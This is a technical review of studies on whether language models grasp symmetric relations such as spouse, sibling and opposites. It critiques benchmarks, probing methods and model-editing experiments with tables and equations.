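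Models had mixed results with "is the opposite of". A model would give justice as the opposite of injustice, but truth as the opposite of justice. To find out why the models sometimes succeeded, the researchers replaced "the opposite of" with "the same as". Many answers stayed the same, so the models produced "high is the same as low" and "low is the same as high". Both relations are symmetric, so checking for symmetry alone would have missed this error. The models had associated "high" with "low", which often occur together in phrases such as "X and Y", largely without using the relation. The objection in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that reversing an English sentence changes its meaning doesn't apply here, because "high is the same as low" is false in either order.

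### When the relation word gives away the answer

Yuan and Vlachos built a dataset of 400,000 examples for their judgement test and kept 100,000 of them for testing. Each example states a fact from Wikidata and then the same fact with the names swapped. The right label is "entailment" (the second statement follows from the first) if the relation is symmetric and "contradiction" if it is asymmetric. The asymmetric relations serve as a control that a test on spouses alone would lack.

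It covers 14 relations. Going by their meanings, five are symmetric, including "is a sibling of", "partially overlaps with" and "is different from". The asymmetric ones include "is the mother of", "is part of" and "is located in". The 14 do not include spouse or "borders". In a second version of every example, the researchers replaced the names with Wikidata's identification codes, as in "Q7024230 is part of Q2231347", so that a model could not use prior knowledge of the entities.

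| Model | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with codes | Examples used in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 48.3% | 49.7% | None |
| RoBERTa-Large, already trained on general entailment | 51.2% | 56.7% | None |
| RoBERTa-Large after retraining, four methods | 100% | 100% | 48 to 400 |

Guessing gives 50%. Smaller models did about as badly before retraining, with scores between 46.7% and 52.3%.

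The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the label depends only on the relation. Every "sibling" example is an entailment and every "mother" example is a contradiction. A list of the 14 relations and their labels would score 100%, and 48 examples provide more than three per relation on average. The training and test data use the same relations, so a model can learn which words go with which label without learning what the words with the same label have in common. Yuan and Vlachos expected the perfect scores for much the same reason, and note that the dataset lacks variety in sentence structure. Withholding some relations from training would be a harder test. If a model trained on "sibling" and "mother" could then classify "spouse" and "employer", it would have learned something more general.

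The scores near chance are also hard to interpret. The researchers gave each test example the label of the training example whose encoding was closest, rather than asking RoBERTa about the two statements. Their main method compares examples by the transformation from the first statement's encoding to the second's. Both statements contain the same relation word, so this may cancel out that word, which alone decides the label. If they also measured the original RoBERTa this way, a score of 50% doesn't show that it represents "sibling" and "mother" alike.

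Yuan and Vlachos published in 2025 but finished the work in December 2023, and the encoders they tested were small even for that time. Their results are evidence about how such models judge sentences, not about whether a current model can recall a sibling in the direction it wasn't trained on.

*Inferring symmetry in natural language* reports an experiment that tested BERT on verbs left out of its fine-tuning. The researchers took 400 sentences from the web that used 20 verbs usually classed as symmetric, such as "marry" and "resemble", and 20 classed as asymmetric, such as "chase" and "hit". People rated how much the meaning of each sentence changed when its participants swapped places. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on sentences with 39 of the verbs and used it to predict the ratings for the fortieth, repeating this for every verb. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings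 at 0.79, compared with 0.49 without fine-tuning.

BERT had not trained on the verb it was rating, so it could not have used a list of labels, but it may have relied on the form of the sentence. About half of the sentences put both participants on the same side of the verb, as in "Anna and Gab kissed", where swapping them makes little difference whatever the verb. A joint subject of this kind was by far the most useful of the hand-picked grammatical features in a simpler model.

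The ratings also vary with context. Although "meet" is on the symmetric list, people rated "This imagery will best meet your Web needs" 4.0 on a scale where 5 means the swapped sentence has a different meaning. "Spouse" and "sibling" rarely vary like this, so the right answer is easier to determine.

### Symmetry tests on newer models

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question, but none gives a current model swapped statements about spouses or siblings alongside swapped statements about parents.

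Asymmetricity-2.0, a much larger successor to the Wikidata dataset, seems closest in subject and does include spouse and "shares border with". Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested 18 open models with at most 9 billion parameters on it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct correctly chose "entailment" for 99.67% of 9,374 swapped statements about symmetric relations. But it also wrongly chose "entailment" for all 2,869 items of the kind "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice". The model accepted almost everything, so its near-perfect score on the swapped statements is no evidence that it understands symmetry.

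Some other models did better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones. The valid conclusions in the table include both swapped statements and chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C".

| Model | Valid conclusions accepted | Self-relations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.6% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 45.9% | 85.2% |
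| Qwen-3.5-4B-Instruct | 78.3% | 63.1% |

The two Llama models have opposite tendencies, so either would seem competent if you looked at only one column. The Qwen models can somewhat distinguish symmetric from asymmetric relations, but they make many mistakes.

Even so, a model could reject a marriage to oneself by noticing that the same name appears twice, without knowing that a parent and a child can't be swapped. The test set of 16,384 items contains four kinds of inference, and none of them swaps an asymmetric relation. The fourth kind labels "A is next to B, B is next to C, so A is next to C" a contradiction, but the conclusion may be true. For example, Belgium borders France, France borders Germany, and Belgium also borders Germany. Since the models could answer only "entailment" or "contradiction", these items have no right answer.

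Contradiction is a symmetric relation, because if one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models changed their answer on about one in ten contradictory pairs of mathematical statements when the order changed. The paper notes that human annotators of an earlier dataset had been less consistent than that. An occasional failure to accept a swapped statement is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept of symmetry.

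### Swapping parts and wholes

In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) tested whether models wrongly accept an asymmetric relation in reverse. They asked GPT-4 and two versions of Llama-2 questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" Whenever a model correctly answered yes, they asked whether the car is a part of the wheel. A model passed on a pair only if it got both answers right, so it could not pass by always answering yes or always answering no.

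On pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 passed 69% of the time when asked questions and 66% when asked to judge statements as true or false. The Llama-2 models scored around chance or well below it. Some of these failures came from the first question, but the models generally answered that one well, so many came from the swapped version.

A lack of knowledge about the objects doesn't explain GPT-4's failures. The researchers had it list the parts of several hundred objects, and a manual check of 300 of the lists found that 97.5% of the parts were correct. When they tested it on pairs made from these lists, it passed only 81% of them with questions and 75% with statements. It could name "wheel" as a part of a car, but could not always reject the claim that a car is part of a wheel.

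A yes-or-no question may understate what a model knows, so Proietti and Lenci also compared the probabilities that the Llama-2 models gave to the two sentences. The correct order was more probable about 75% of the time. For random pairs, such as a zebra and a table, they expected each order to be more probable about half the time, and both models did significantly better than that on real part-whole pairs. The models had therefore learned something about direction that their answers to questions mostly didn't show.

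These tests use real objects and state no premise in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and its familiarity with the names can affect the result. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) had models judge a fact and its logically equivalent inverse, and attributes the difference between the models' judgments of the two to how often the entities occur in pretraining text. A fair comparison of "spouse" with "parent" would need names that appear about equally often in that text, or invented names.

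### Equality and order with invented items

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested a symmetric relation (equality) and an asymmetric one (being smaller than) on invented items in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*. They added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the vectors that represent those tokens. The models learned from yes-or-no questions about both relations and then answered questions they had not seen.

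With the minimum number of training facts, Llama answered questions about swapped equalities correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was trained on a chain of facts in which each item was smaller than the next, it rejected the swapped versions only 1% of the time. This is over-reversal in almost every case, but the right answer to every training question was positive, so the model may have learned mostly to agree.

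The researchers then added examples of the relations' other properties. For "smaller than", these included pairs from further along the chain and negative examples stating that no item is smaller than itself. Llama now rejected swapped pairs more often the further apart the items were, from 12% for neighbours to 97% for the ends of a ten-item chain. A model that had learned that "smaller than" is asymmetric would reject all swapped pairs equally often. Llama seems instead to have placed the items on a rough scale and compared their positions, which is easier when they are far apart. The vectors it learned support this, since they formed a curve like the one ordinary numbers form in the same model.

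With the added examples, Llama scored between 62% and 72% on swapped equalities, and Mistral scored between 40% and 49%. Llama thus had some grasp of symmetry here, but its answers about neighbouring items on the "smaller than" chain show that it also accepts invalid swaps.

Shaki and colleagues take the success on equality as evidence that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is", which can state an identity or merely describe something, but their experiment doesn't test this very well. Every question contained both items and required only a yes or no, so the model never had to produce a missing name. Their method also adjusted both items' vectors at once, so it could store equality by moving the vectors closer together, and closeness is the same in both directions. Next-token training on "Ana is the spouse of Ben" lacks this built-in symmetry. The word "spouse" also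 doesn't have the ambiguity of "is", yet Zhu and colleagues' models still had trouble recalling spouses in reverse.

### Opposites and kinds in current models

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) comes closest to a full comparison on current models. It covers 17 models, including GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Each model received two dictionary definitions and chose from a list of five the relation between the things defined, then did the same with the definitions in the opposite order. The definitions omitted the defined words, which made it harder for a model to rely on words that often occur together, such as "high" and "low".

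Being opposites is a symmetric relation, so a model's answer should stay the same when the two definitions are swapped. "Kind of" and "part of" are asymmetric, so the answer should change to the inverse. For example, if the model classifies the first definition as a kind of the second, it should classify the second as a kind of the first after the swap.

| Relation | Pairs | Right in both orders, no examples given | Right in both orders, five examples given |
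|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 78 | 50% | 73% |
| Kind of | 2,332 | 22% | 18% |
| Part of | 659 | 3% | 4% |

These are averages over all 17 models. For "kind of", the most common result was one right answer and one wrong one. In these cases, the models gave the same label in both orders 68% of the time without examples and 74% with them. Cao and colleagues describe this as treating an asymmetric relation as symmetric. A slightly different reading is that the models detected that one thing was a kind of the other without identifying which was which. Replacing the technical names of the relations with plain descriptions made no significant difference in preliminary experiments, so unfamiliar terminology does not explain the errors.

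The models scored better on opposites partly because they are biased towards that answer. When they gave consistent but wrong answers about "kind of" pairs, more than half of those answers were "opposites". A model with this bias will do well on real opposites for the same reason that Llama-3.2-1B did well on swapped marriages.

However, individual models differed widely from these averages. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Luna had an F1 score of 0.72 on both opposites and "kind of", while Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 0.57 on opposites and 0.71 on "kind of". F1 penalises both missed pairs and false ones, and a perfect score is 1. A model can only score this high on "kind of" if it reverses its answer correctly for most pairs, so the strongest models in the test usually did distinguish the direction of that relation. All of them answered with a single digit and without reasoning first,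 so the scores probably understate what they can do when they have time to compare the two orders.

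## Whether a model holds one two-way fact or two one-way facts

A model that can name each spouse when given the other may store the marriage as one fact that it uses in both directions, or as two separate facts, one for each direction. Asking the model about the couple doesn't show which is true, because both would produce the right names. Researchers have therefore examined the vectors inside models, and have changed one direction of a fact to see whether the other changes too.

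At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers usually take the hidden state at the last token of a name as the model's vector for that person. A model that represented marriage as a type of relation would use one rule to connect the vectors of all couples, instead of a separate link for each couple.

### Three forms a relation could take

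Let $s$ be the vector of the person in the question and $o$ the vector of the answer. The simplest rule is a translation, which adds the same vector $v$ for every couple:

$$o = s + v.$$

Suppose a model stores "spouse" as a fixed vector $v$, which it adds to Ana's vector $s$ to get her husband Ben's vector $o$, so $o = s + v$. Older word vectors roughly follow this pattern, since the step from "man" to "king" is close to the step from "woman" to "queen". If the relation is symmetric, the same step must also lead from Ben back to Ana, so $s = o + v$. Combining the two equations gives $s = s + 2v$, which is true only if $v = 0$. Ana and Ben would then have the same vector, so the model couldn't tell them apart.

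A linear map is more flexible. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant:

$$o = Ws + b.$$

For a symmetric relation, applying the map again must lead back to the start:

$$s = Wo + b = W^2 s + Wb + b.$$

Applying the map $Wx + b$ twice must return every married person's original vector. If these vectors spread over the whole space, this requires $W^2 = I$ and $Wb = -b$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. One way to meet this condition is to give each vector two halves. Ana's vector is $(p, q)$, where $p$ identifies her and $q$ identifies her partner, Ben, whose vector is $(q, p)$. The map swaps the halves, so applying it twice restores the original. Ana and Ben still have different vectors, and the same map works for every couple.

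A linear map gives only one answer per person, which suits marriage better than siblinghood. If Ana has two brothers, the map can't output both of their vectors. The bilinear score described earlier avoids this problem because it rates a pair of people instead of producing an answer:

$$f(s, o) = s^\top M o.$$

Both brothers can score highly with Ana. A symmetric relation requires $M$ to equal its transpose $M^\top$ (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), at least on the part of the space that people's vectors occupy. Any matrix also splits into a part that ignores the order of the names and a part that changes sign with it:

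$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top) + \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top).$$

Suppose true statements score 1 and false ones 0. For a married couple, both orders are true, so the first part contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. For a parent and child, only one order is true, and each part contributes ½ to the true statement's score. The second part therefore measures how far a relation departs from symmetry.

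### Families with missing parents

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* tests all three forms on models trained from scratch. The researchers invented 1,000 families of ten people and wrote each fact as a bare sentence, such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Curtis. Everyone in a family shares a middle and last name. Each family has 36 facts covering eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister). For half of the families, the researchers withheld the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, then tested whether the models could supply them.

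The remaining facts about those families link a person only to a spouse, sibling, or child, so no chain of them leads from a child to a parent. To find Julian's mother, a model has to reverse "Ebony Scott Wall son Julian Scott Wall". It can learn to do this only from the other 500 families, whose facts appear in both directions.

Each family formed one document, with its sentences in random order. The researchers generated 1,000 arrangements per family and trained the models on each one 20 times, so each fact appeared 20,000 times in training. The shuffling sometimes put a child's name just before a parent's, the kind of incidental exposure that the association view relies on, but it did the same for every other member of the family. A model that had learned only who belonged to the family and which members were mothers would have to choose among three women.

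The researchers trained 27 autoregressive models with about 206 million parameters each, using nine weight decay settings from 0 to 6 and three random seeds per setting. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. The models with weight decay below 1 all did poorly on the missing parents. At higher settings, results depended on the seed, with some models still failing and others getting nearly every parent right. For closer study, they picked a failed model, with accuracy below 40%, and a successful one, with accuracy above 98%. The failed model did little better than guessing among the three candidates.

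These successes are strong evidence against the claim that next-token training can never produce reversal. Ma and colleagues had to add sentences about every couple in their test, but these models learned the reverse direction from other families. Weight decay may help because one rule shared by all families needs smaller weights than thousands of separate links. But it wasn't sufficient, since some models with the same weight decay learned to reverse and others didn't.

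### The form inside the successful models

To find out which form the models used, the researchers fitted probes, simple formulas for testing what information hidden states contain. They fitted each probe to 125 families and tested it on 125 others, all from the half with complete facts, so a probe could succeed only if its rule also worked for new people. A probe that identified the family and the relation but not the person in the question would score one third.

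In the successful models, the bilinear probe's score peaked above 95% in the middle layers (6 to 9), while the linear and translation probes stayed near or below one third. In the failed models, all three probes did badly.

The comparison between forms favors the bilinear probe, which fits a matrix of about 800,000 numbers for each relation, while the translation has only 896. The researchers also estimated the linear map from the model's own computation instead of fitting it to the right answers. For these reasons alone, one would expect the bilinear probe to do best. The comparison between models is more convincing, because the same flexible probe failed on models that couldn't reverse facts.

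The paper also states that linear and translation forms cannot capture symmetric relations. This is too strong for linear maps, given the example with two halves. The results show which form fitted these models, not which forms could work in principle.

The translation probe did succeed on one pair of relations in the successful models, husband and wife. It works there because the two are an inverse pair, not a single symmetric relation. Going from Ana to Ben adds a "husband" vector $v_h$, and going back adds a "wife" vector $v_w$. Returning to the start requires only

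$$v_w = -v_h,$$

so the two vectors can be as long as they need to be. Roughly speaking, the partners could share a vector except for a component that marks sex. "Husband" would add the difference and "wife" would subtract it. If "spouse" replaced both words, the two vectors would have to be equal as well as opposite, which forces them to be zero.

A translation can't fit "son", because both parents have the same son, and adding one vector to two different vectors can't give the same result. It could fit "brother" and "sister" in this dataset, where every sibling pair is a boy and a girl, but the models evidently did not learn vectors for the siblings that allow this.

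The dataset has no gender-neutral relation such as "spouse" or "sibling", but a successful model could build one from the gendered relations it has learned. Adding the scores for "husband" and "wife" gives a score for "spouse" with the matrix $M_h + M_w$, which is symmetric if $M_w = M_h^\top$. Testing whether the model would use such a combination for the word "spouse" would require training text containing that word.

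### Why the transpose test shows less than it seems to

The researchers tested whether $M_h^\top$ works as a matrix for "wife", and did the same for "brother" and "sister". In the successful models, the transposed matrices scored highly in the same middle layers as the original probe. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have learned an algebra of relations.

However, the fitting procedure makes this result almost automatic. Let $A$ be a table with one person's vector in each row, and let $X$ be a table of facts, with a 1 for each true pair and a 0 for every other. The best-fitting matrix solves

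$$A^\top A M A^\top A + \lambda M = A^\top X A,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the procedure favours small numbers. Transposing both sides gives the same equation with $M^\top$ in place of $M$ and $X^\top$ in place of $X$. In this dataset, every woman with a husband is listed as his wife. The table for "wife" is therefore exactly the transposed table for "husband", and with the same $\lambda$ the two fitted matrices must be transposes too. This would be true even if the vectors were random. The same goes for "brother" and "sister", since every sibling pair is mixed.

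So the transpose test adds little to the original probe result. Similarly, if researchers fitted a matrix for "spouse" to both orders of every couple, they would always find $M = M^\top$, whatever the model had learned. A fair test would fit the matrix on only one order of each couple, then check whether it gives the swapped pairs high scores.

In the composition test, the researchers multiplied the matrices for "husband" and "mother" and used the product to find fathers, since one's mother's husband is one's father in these families. They also tried three similar combinations. The products worked well in the successful models and badly in the failed ones. The fitting procedure does not guarantee this result, so it is better evidence that the successful models represent relations in a reusable form.

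### Changing a husband

The editing experiment bears more directly on whether a model holds a marriage as one fact or two. In each trial, the researchers changed the husband in a single fact. For example, an edit might replace Ana's husband, Ben, with Carl, another member of the family. The order view predicts that the model will then name Carl as Ana's husband but not Ana as Carl's wife.

The researchers made 50 such edits per model by fine-tuning on the new sentence alone. They updated only one matrix in one layer, and repeated the experiment for each of the 12 layers. All the edited facts came from families whose facts had appeared in both directions in training, so even the failed models could name each man's wife.

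Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost every time. The change spread to related facts in the successful models, but hardly any of those facts changed in the failed ones. The successful models also preserved unrelated facts better. The spread to related facts is the paper's strongest evidence for a two-way representation, because changing one of two independent records should not change the other.

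The measure of how well an edit spreads, though, averages results for the new husband's wife with results for facts about the children, whose father is supposed to become Carl. In real life, a woman's remarriage doesn't change who her children's father is, so the inference is reasonable only in this dataset, where every husband is the father of his wife's children.

The researchers also did not count Ben's marriage among the facts that should change, although a model should no longer name Ana as Ben's wife if marriage is exclusive. To measure damage to unrelated facts, they used all the family's other facts except those involving Carl. Taken literally, this definition would give a model credit for still naming Ana as Ben's wife.

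Across models, the peak accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread, with an $R^2$ of 0.939 (1 is a perfect fit). The fit is probably this close partly because the models divide into successful and failed ones, and a straight line can fit two separate clusters well. Edits to layers 1 to 4, which come before the layers where the probe peaked, spread best. The researchers suggest that an edit has to act while the model is still building its representation of a person. They also suspect that particular attention heads, the components that compare tokens with one another, implement the bilinear form, but they did not disable any heads to test this.

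### Models that reverse facts without an obvious two-way form

Coda-Forno and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In models that had learned to reverse facts through masked training, they found little sign that the two directions shared a representation.

They compared BERT-style masking with a method that trains an autoregressive model to restore a masked copy of each sentence. They used three main tests: the invented relations described earlier, comparisons of made-up things such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities. They trained small models from scratch for the first test and fine-tuned BERT-Large and Gemma-3 4B for the other two.

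| Training method | Invented relations | Nonsense comparisons | Fictional celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-style masking | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Autoregressive, with masked copies | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Masking that never hides the first name | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are accuracies on reverse queries about facts that the models had seen in one direction. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero.

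In another experiment, the researchers hid the first name and the relation but never the second name. The model then scored 0% when asked for the second name in the trained order, so having that name visible in every example had not taught the model to produce it. This supports the order view's core claim that each direction needs its own training signal.

A model could still reverse facts just by associating the two names. Coda-Forno and colleagues checked for this with sentences such as "glon are more dangerous than", which should not be completed with "femp". Their models never gave the wrongly reversed answer, either on these sentences or on the invented relations. They did better than Kassner and colleagues' BERT, which swapped the names for almost every relation. However, most of the facts in the invented-relation data appeared with separate tokens for a relation and its inverse, so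 that data contained clear evidence that the relation mattered.

### What distances and linear probes can miss

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared representation by comparing each model's internal state just before it answered a forward query with its state just before it answered the corresponding reverse query, averaging over 20 facts. The two states were far apart. In the BERT-style model, a fact was about as distant from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. In the autoregressive model, facts that shared a first name were closer together than a fact and its reverse.

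One would expect this from two separate records, but a single two-way record could produce the same result. The model's states should differ between the two questions because it is preparing to output "Ben" when asked for Ana's spouse and "Ana" when asked for Ben's. In the example with two halves, the vectors $(p, q)$ and $(q, p)$ can be as far apart as those of two strangers, even though the same map turns one spouse's vector into the other's for every couple.

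The researchers recognised that distance alone couldn't settle the question, so they also looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. For each fact, they computed

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = \text{fact} - \text{reversed fact}$$

and compared it with the difference between the same fact and some other fact. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For the autoregressive model, it did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated or shared only the relation. For the BERT-style model, it had trouble mainly when the other fact shared the first name.

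This result counts against a translation, which would make all the reversal differences point in a similar direction. It is much weaker evidence about the other two forms. When the two kinds of difference have the same average and occur equally often, the best logistic regression gives every input a probability of 50%. In the two-halves example, the average difference is zero for both married couples and random pairs, so the classifier would fail even though the relation is perfectly symmetric and follows a linear map.

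The problem is worse for truly symmetric relations because either partner can come first. Each difference can then appear with a plus or a minus sign, so no constant step can describe them all. Coda-Forno and colleagues used different tokens for a relation and its inverse, which at least made a constant step possible. They acknowledge that their probe doesn't rule out a nonlinear mapping between the two directions, but it also doesn't rule out every linear one.

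The autoregressive model groups facts by the first name in each fact more than the BERT-style model does when measured by distance, but less when measured by the linear probe. The paper allows that the masked models might count as generalising if judged by their behaviour, and treats separate storage as a question of implementation.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies disagree about whether next-token training can produce reversal, but differences in the training may explain this.

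| | Family experiment | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Training of the models that reversed facts** | Next-token prediction | Masking |
| **Results of next-token training** | Near-perfect in some runs with high weight decay | Near zero |
| **Text in the from-scratch data** | All of a family's facts in one document | One fact at a time, with random tokens around it |
| **Vectors compared** | Those of the two people | Those of the two queries, just before the answer |
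| **Forms tested** | Translation, linear and bilinear | Closeness and a constant step |

The family documents may have made the rule easier to learn. When a document from a complete family states that Katrina's son is Zachary and later that Zachary's mother is Katrina, the model can use the first sentence to predict the second. This trains it to reverse a fact in its context, which might affect how it stores facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues' isolated sentences did not provide this training. Weight decay may also matter, since next-token models failed in the family experiment too when weight decay was low.

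The claims about representation don't clearly conflict. In the family experiment, successful next-token models had a bilinear form. Coda-Forno and colleagues had no successful next-token models to examine, and they didn't fit a bilinear probe to their masked models. The same model could pass the bilinear test and still have large distances between its forward and reverse queries.

Editing would be a better way to compare the two. If masked training creates two independent records, changing "A > B" to "A > C" should leave the model unable to name A when given C and the reverse relation. If the edit also changes the reverse relation, as it did in the successful family models, the two directions must share something that the distances and linear probes did not detect.

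### Reading relations from ordinary models

Both studies relied on artificial data, and according to the family experiment's paper, large pretrained models may not contain a bilinear form. Work on such models has mostly used the linear form. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested it on 47 relations in GPT-J, an autoregressive model with 6 billion parameters, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They estimated $W$ and $b$ for each relation from eight examples, then measured how often the map gave the same answer as the full model for new subjects. The relations did not include spouse, sibling or "borders", but some are useful for comparison.

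| Relation | Different answers in the data | Agreement with GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
| Adjective to its opposite | 95 | 69% |
| Superhero to archnemesis | 90 | 30% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% |

Symmetry doesn't seem to determine whether a linear map works. The map worked much better for opposites, which are symmetric, than for archenemies, which usually are too. These two relations have about the same number of possible answers. The map worked best for capitals, which are not symmetric. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that names of people and companies are hard because there are so many possible answers.

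Even a perfect linear map for "spouse" would not show whether the model holds one two-way fact or two one-way facts. The map takes a person's vector from an early or middle layer and produces the state from which the model predicts the next word. Its output is a different kind of vector from its input, so a researcher can't apply the map twice to see whether it returns the original person. A researcher could check that it gives "Ben" for Ana and "Ana" for Ben, but it would also do this if the model had stored the two facts separately, because the map could just be reading the name stored with each person.

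Inverting the map wouldn't retrieve Ana from Ben either. Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse of $W$ to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar. For a marriage, this method would change Ana's vector so that the model names another husband.

Later work suggests that these maps depend heavily on what the model associates with the person in the question. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, 2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, and found agreement of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They then used the neutral prompt "is known for" to measure what the model would produce about each subject without being given the relation. Across 28 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the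 linear maps.

When OLMo wrote freely about a person, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time and the mother 10%. If Rohweder and colleagues are right, a linear map for "spouse" might work from a little-known husband to a film star but not from the star to the husband. The asymmetry would come from a difference between the two people's vectors, and wouldn't show that the model treats marriage itself as one-way. It would also fit two one-way facts better than one two-way fact.

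Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether a map for one relation works on another. A map for the gender associated with an occupation worked about as well for the gender associated with a personality trait. The maps for opposites of adjectives and opposites of nouns also worked on each other's relations. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than representing each relation separately. Their dataset labels every relation as symmetric or not, but the relations whose maps were interchangeable shared a kind of answer. The maps for opposites therefore have something general in common, but this is not evidence that symmetry gives opposites, spouses and siblings a shared form.

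Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing symmetry itself in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They fitted bilinear scores to six relations between words in autoregressive, masked and diffusion models, then checked whether the scores had the relations' logical properties, such as symmetry. They argue that a probe should learn such a property without seeing explicit examples of it, which for symmetry means not giving the probe both orders of a pair. This avoids the problem with the transpose test on families. The models' vectors reflected the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well, and those of symmetric relations less well.

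The symmetric relations in that study were synonymy and antonymy, and synonyms may be difficult for reasons unrelated to symmetry. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained linear probes to identify the relation between two words from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. At the best layer, the probes recognised 98% of antonyms but only 74% of synonyms, the highest and lowest rates among the four relations, even though both are symmetric. The rates for more general and more specific terms fell in between.

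## What models trained on ordinary text do with real spouses, siblings and borders

Tests on real spouses, siblings and borders measure how often ordinary models answer in both directions, but they can't show whether a model inferred one direction from the other, since its training text may state both.

### The 2023 symmetry score

*Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* measured this directly in 2023. Its symmetry test contains 1,401 facts covering 11 symmetric relations, taken from a dataset that links Wikidata facts to Wikipedia abstracts. The researchers turned each pair into two unfinished sentences, such as "Lisa Simpson is a sibling of __" and "Bart Simpson is a sibling of __". They tried several paraphrases of each sentence and kept the model's best answer. The symmetry score is

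$$\frac{\text{pairs right in both directions}}{\text{pairs right in at least one direction}}.$$

Suppose a model answers questions about ten couples. It gets both directions right for two couples, one direction right for three, and neither for the other five. Its symmetry score is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, because couples it gets wrong in both directions don't count. A model that got both directions right for one couple and neither for the other nine would score 100%.

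| Model (2023 results) | Symmetry, first answer only | Symmetry, top five answers | Asymmetry, first answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.86% | 32.95% | 7.00% |
| RoBERTa | 8.51% | 21.37% | 7.50% |
| T5 | 8.33% | 4.26% | 2.30% |
| GPT-3 | 7.33% | 25.80% | 13.10% |
| GPT-4 | 38.19% | not reported | 21.80% |

GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, but of the pairs it knew in at least one direction, it failed on more than 60% in the other. The differences between the weaker models are less meaningful. T5's score of 8.33% could come from one success in twelve pairs, so it may rest on very few facts.

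BERT's lead over GPT-3 is also doubtful. The researchers gave BERT one blank for each token of the answer, which revealed the name's length, and averaged its accuracy over the blanks. BERT could therefore get half the credit for "Michelle Obama is married to __ __" by repeating her surname.

The asymmetry scores mostly measure how many facts a model can recall, so they don't provide the control that a symmetry test needs. The denominator includes facts the model never learned, which lowers the score. The model must also avoid producing the swapped fact, but this is often very easy. For date of birth, one of the 90 relations, a model is unlikely to claim that a date was born on a person. Subtracting GPT-4's asymmetry score of 21.80% from 38.19% therefore doesn't show how well it told the two kinds of relation apart.

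### Why the score can't identify a rule

A model that has read both Ana's and Ben's biographies can score 100% on the couple with two separate facts, just as it could with a rule. Separate facts can also produce a middling score. Let $p$ be the chance that a model answers correctly in one direction, and suppose that success in one direction has no bearing on success in the other. The expected symmetry score is then about

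$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

With $p$ at 55%, this comes to 38%, almost exactly GPT-4's result. The two directions are unlikely to be independent, because a couple with a lot of press coverage is easier in both. That would raise the score even if the model used no symmetry rule.

The 2023 paper argues that GPT-4 used more than memorised facts, based on how well connected each pair's two entities were, on average, in the dataset. The pairs that GPT-4 got right in both directions had much the same spread of averages as the whole test, although they seemed to need a certain minimum. But an average hides the difference between partners, so a star with 1,000 links and a spouse with 10 have the same average as a couple with 500 and 510. If GPT-4 failed whenever one partner was obscure, this analysis could easily fail to show it.

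A low score doesn't show that a model has failed to learn symmetry either, since it may have learned that marriage works both ways and still fail to produce the spouse's name. *ThinkEval* (2025) reports an example from Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered Blake Shelton when asked for Nicole Richie's spouse, and Ashlee Simpson when asked for Joel Madden's, but it correctly answered yes when asked whether Joel Madden's spouse is Nicole Richie. It could be able to recognise the fact but not recall it, or it could simply tend to answer yes. Its later errors in naming the couple's children lend some support to the second explanation.

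### More than one right answer

People don't score 100% on tests like this either. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) compared people with six models on antonyms and synonyms, two symmetric relations between words. Both completed sentences such as "a [word] is the opposite of a __". Four people answered each item with up to five words, and the researchers pooled these answers into one ranked list. A pair counted as a success if each word appeared among the top five answers for the other.

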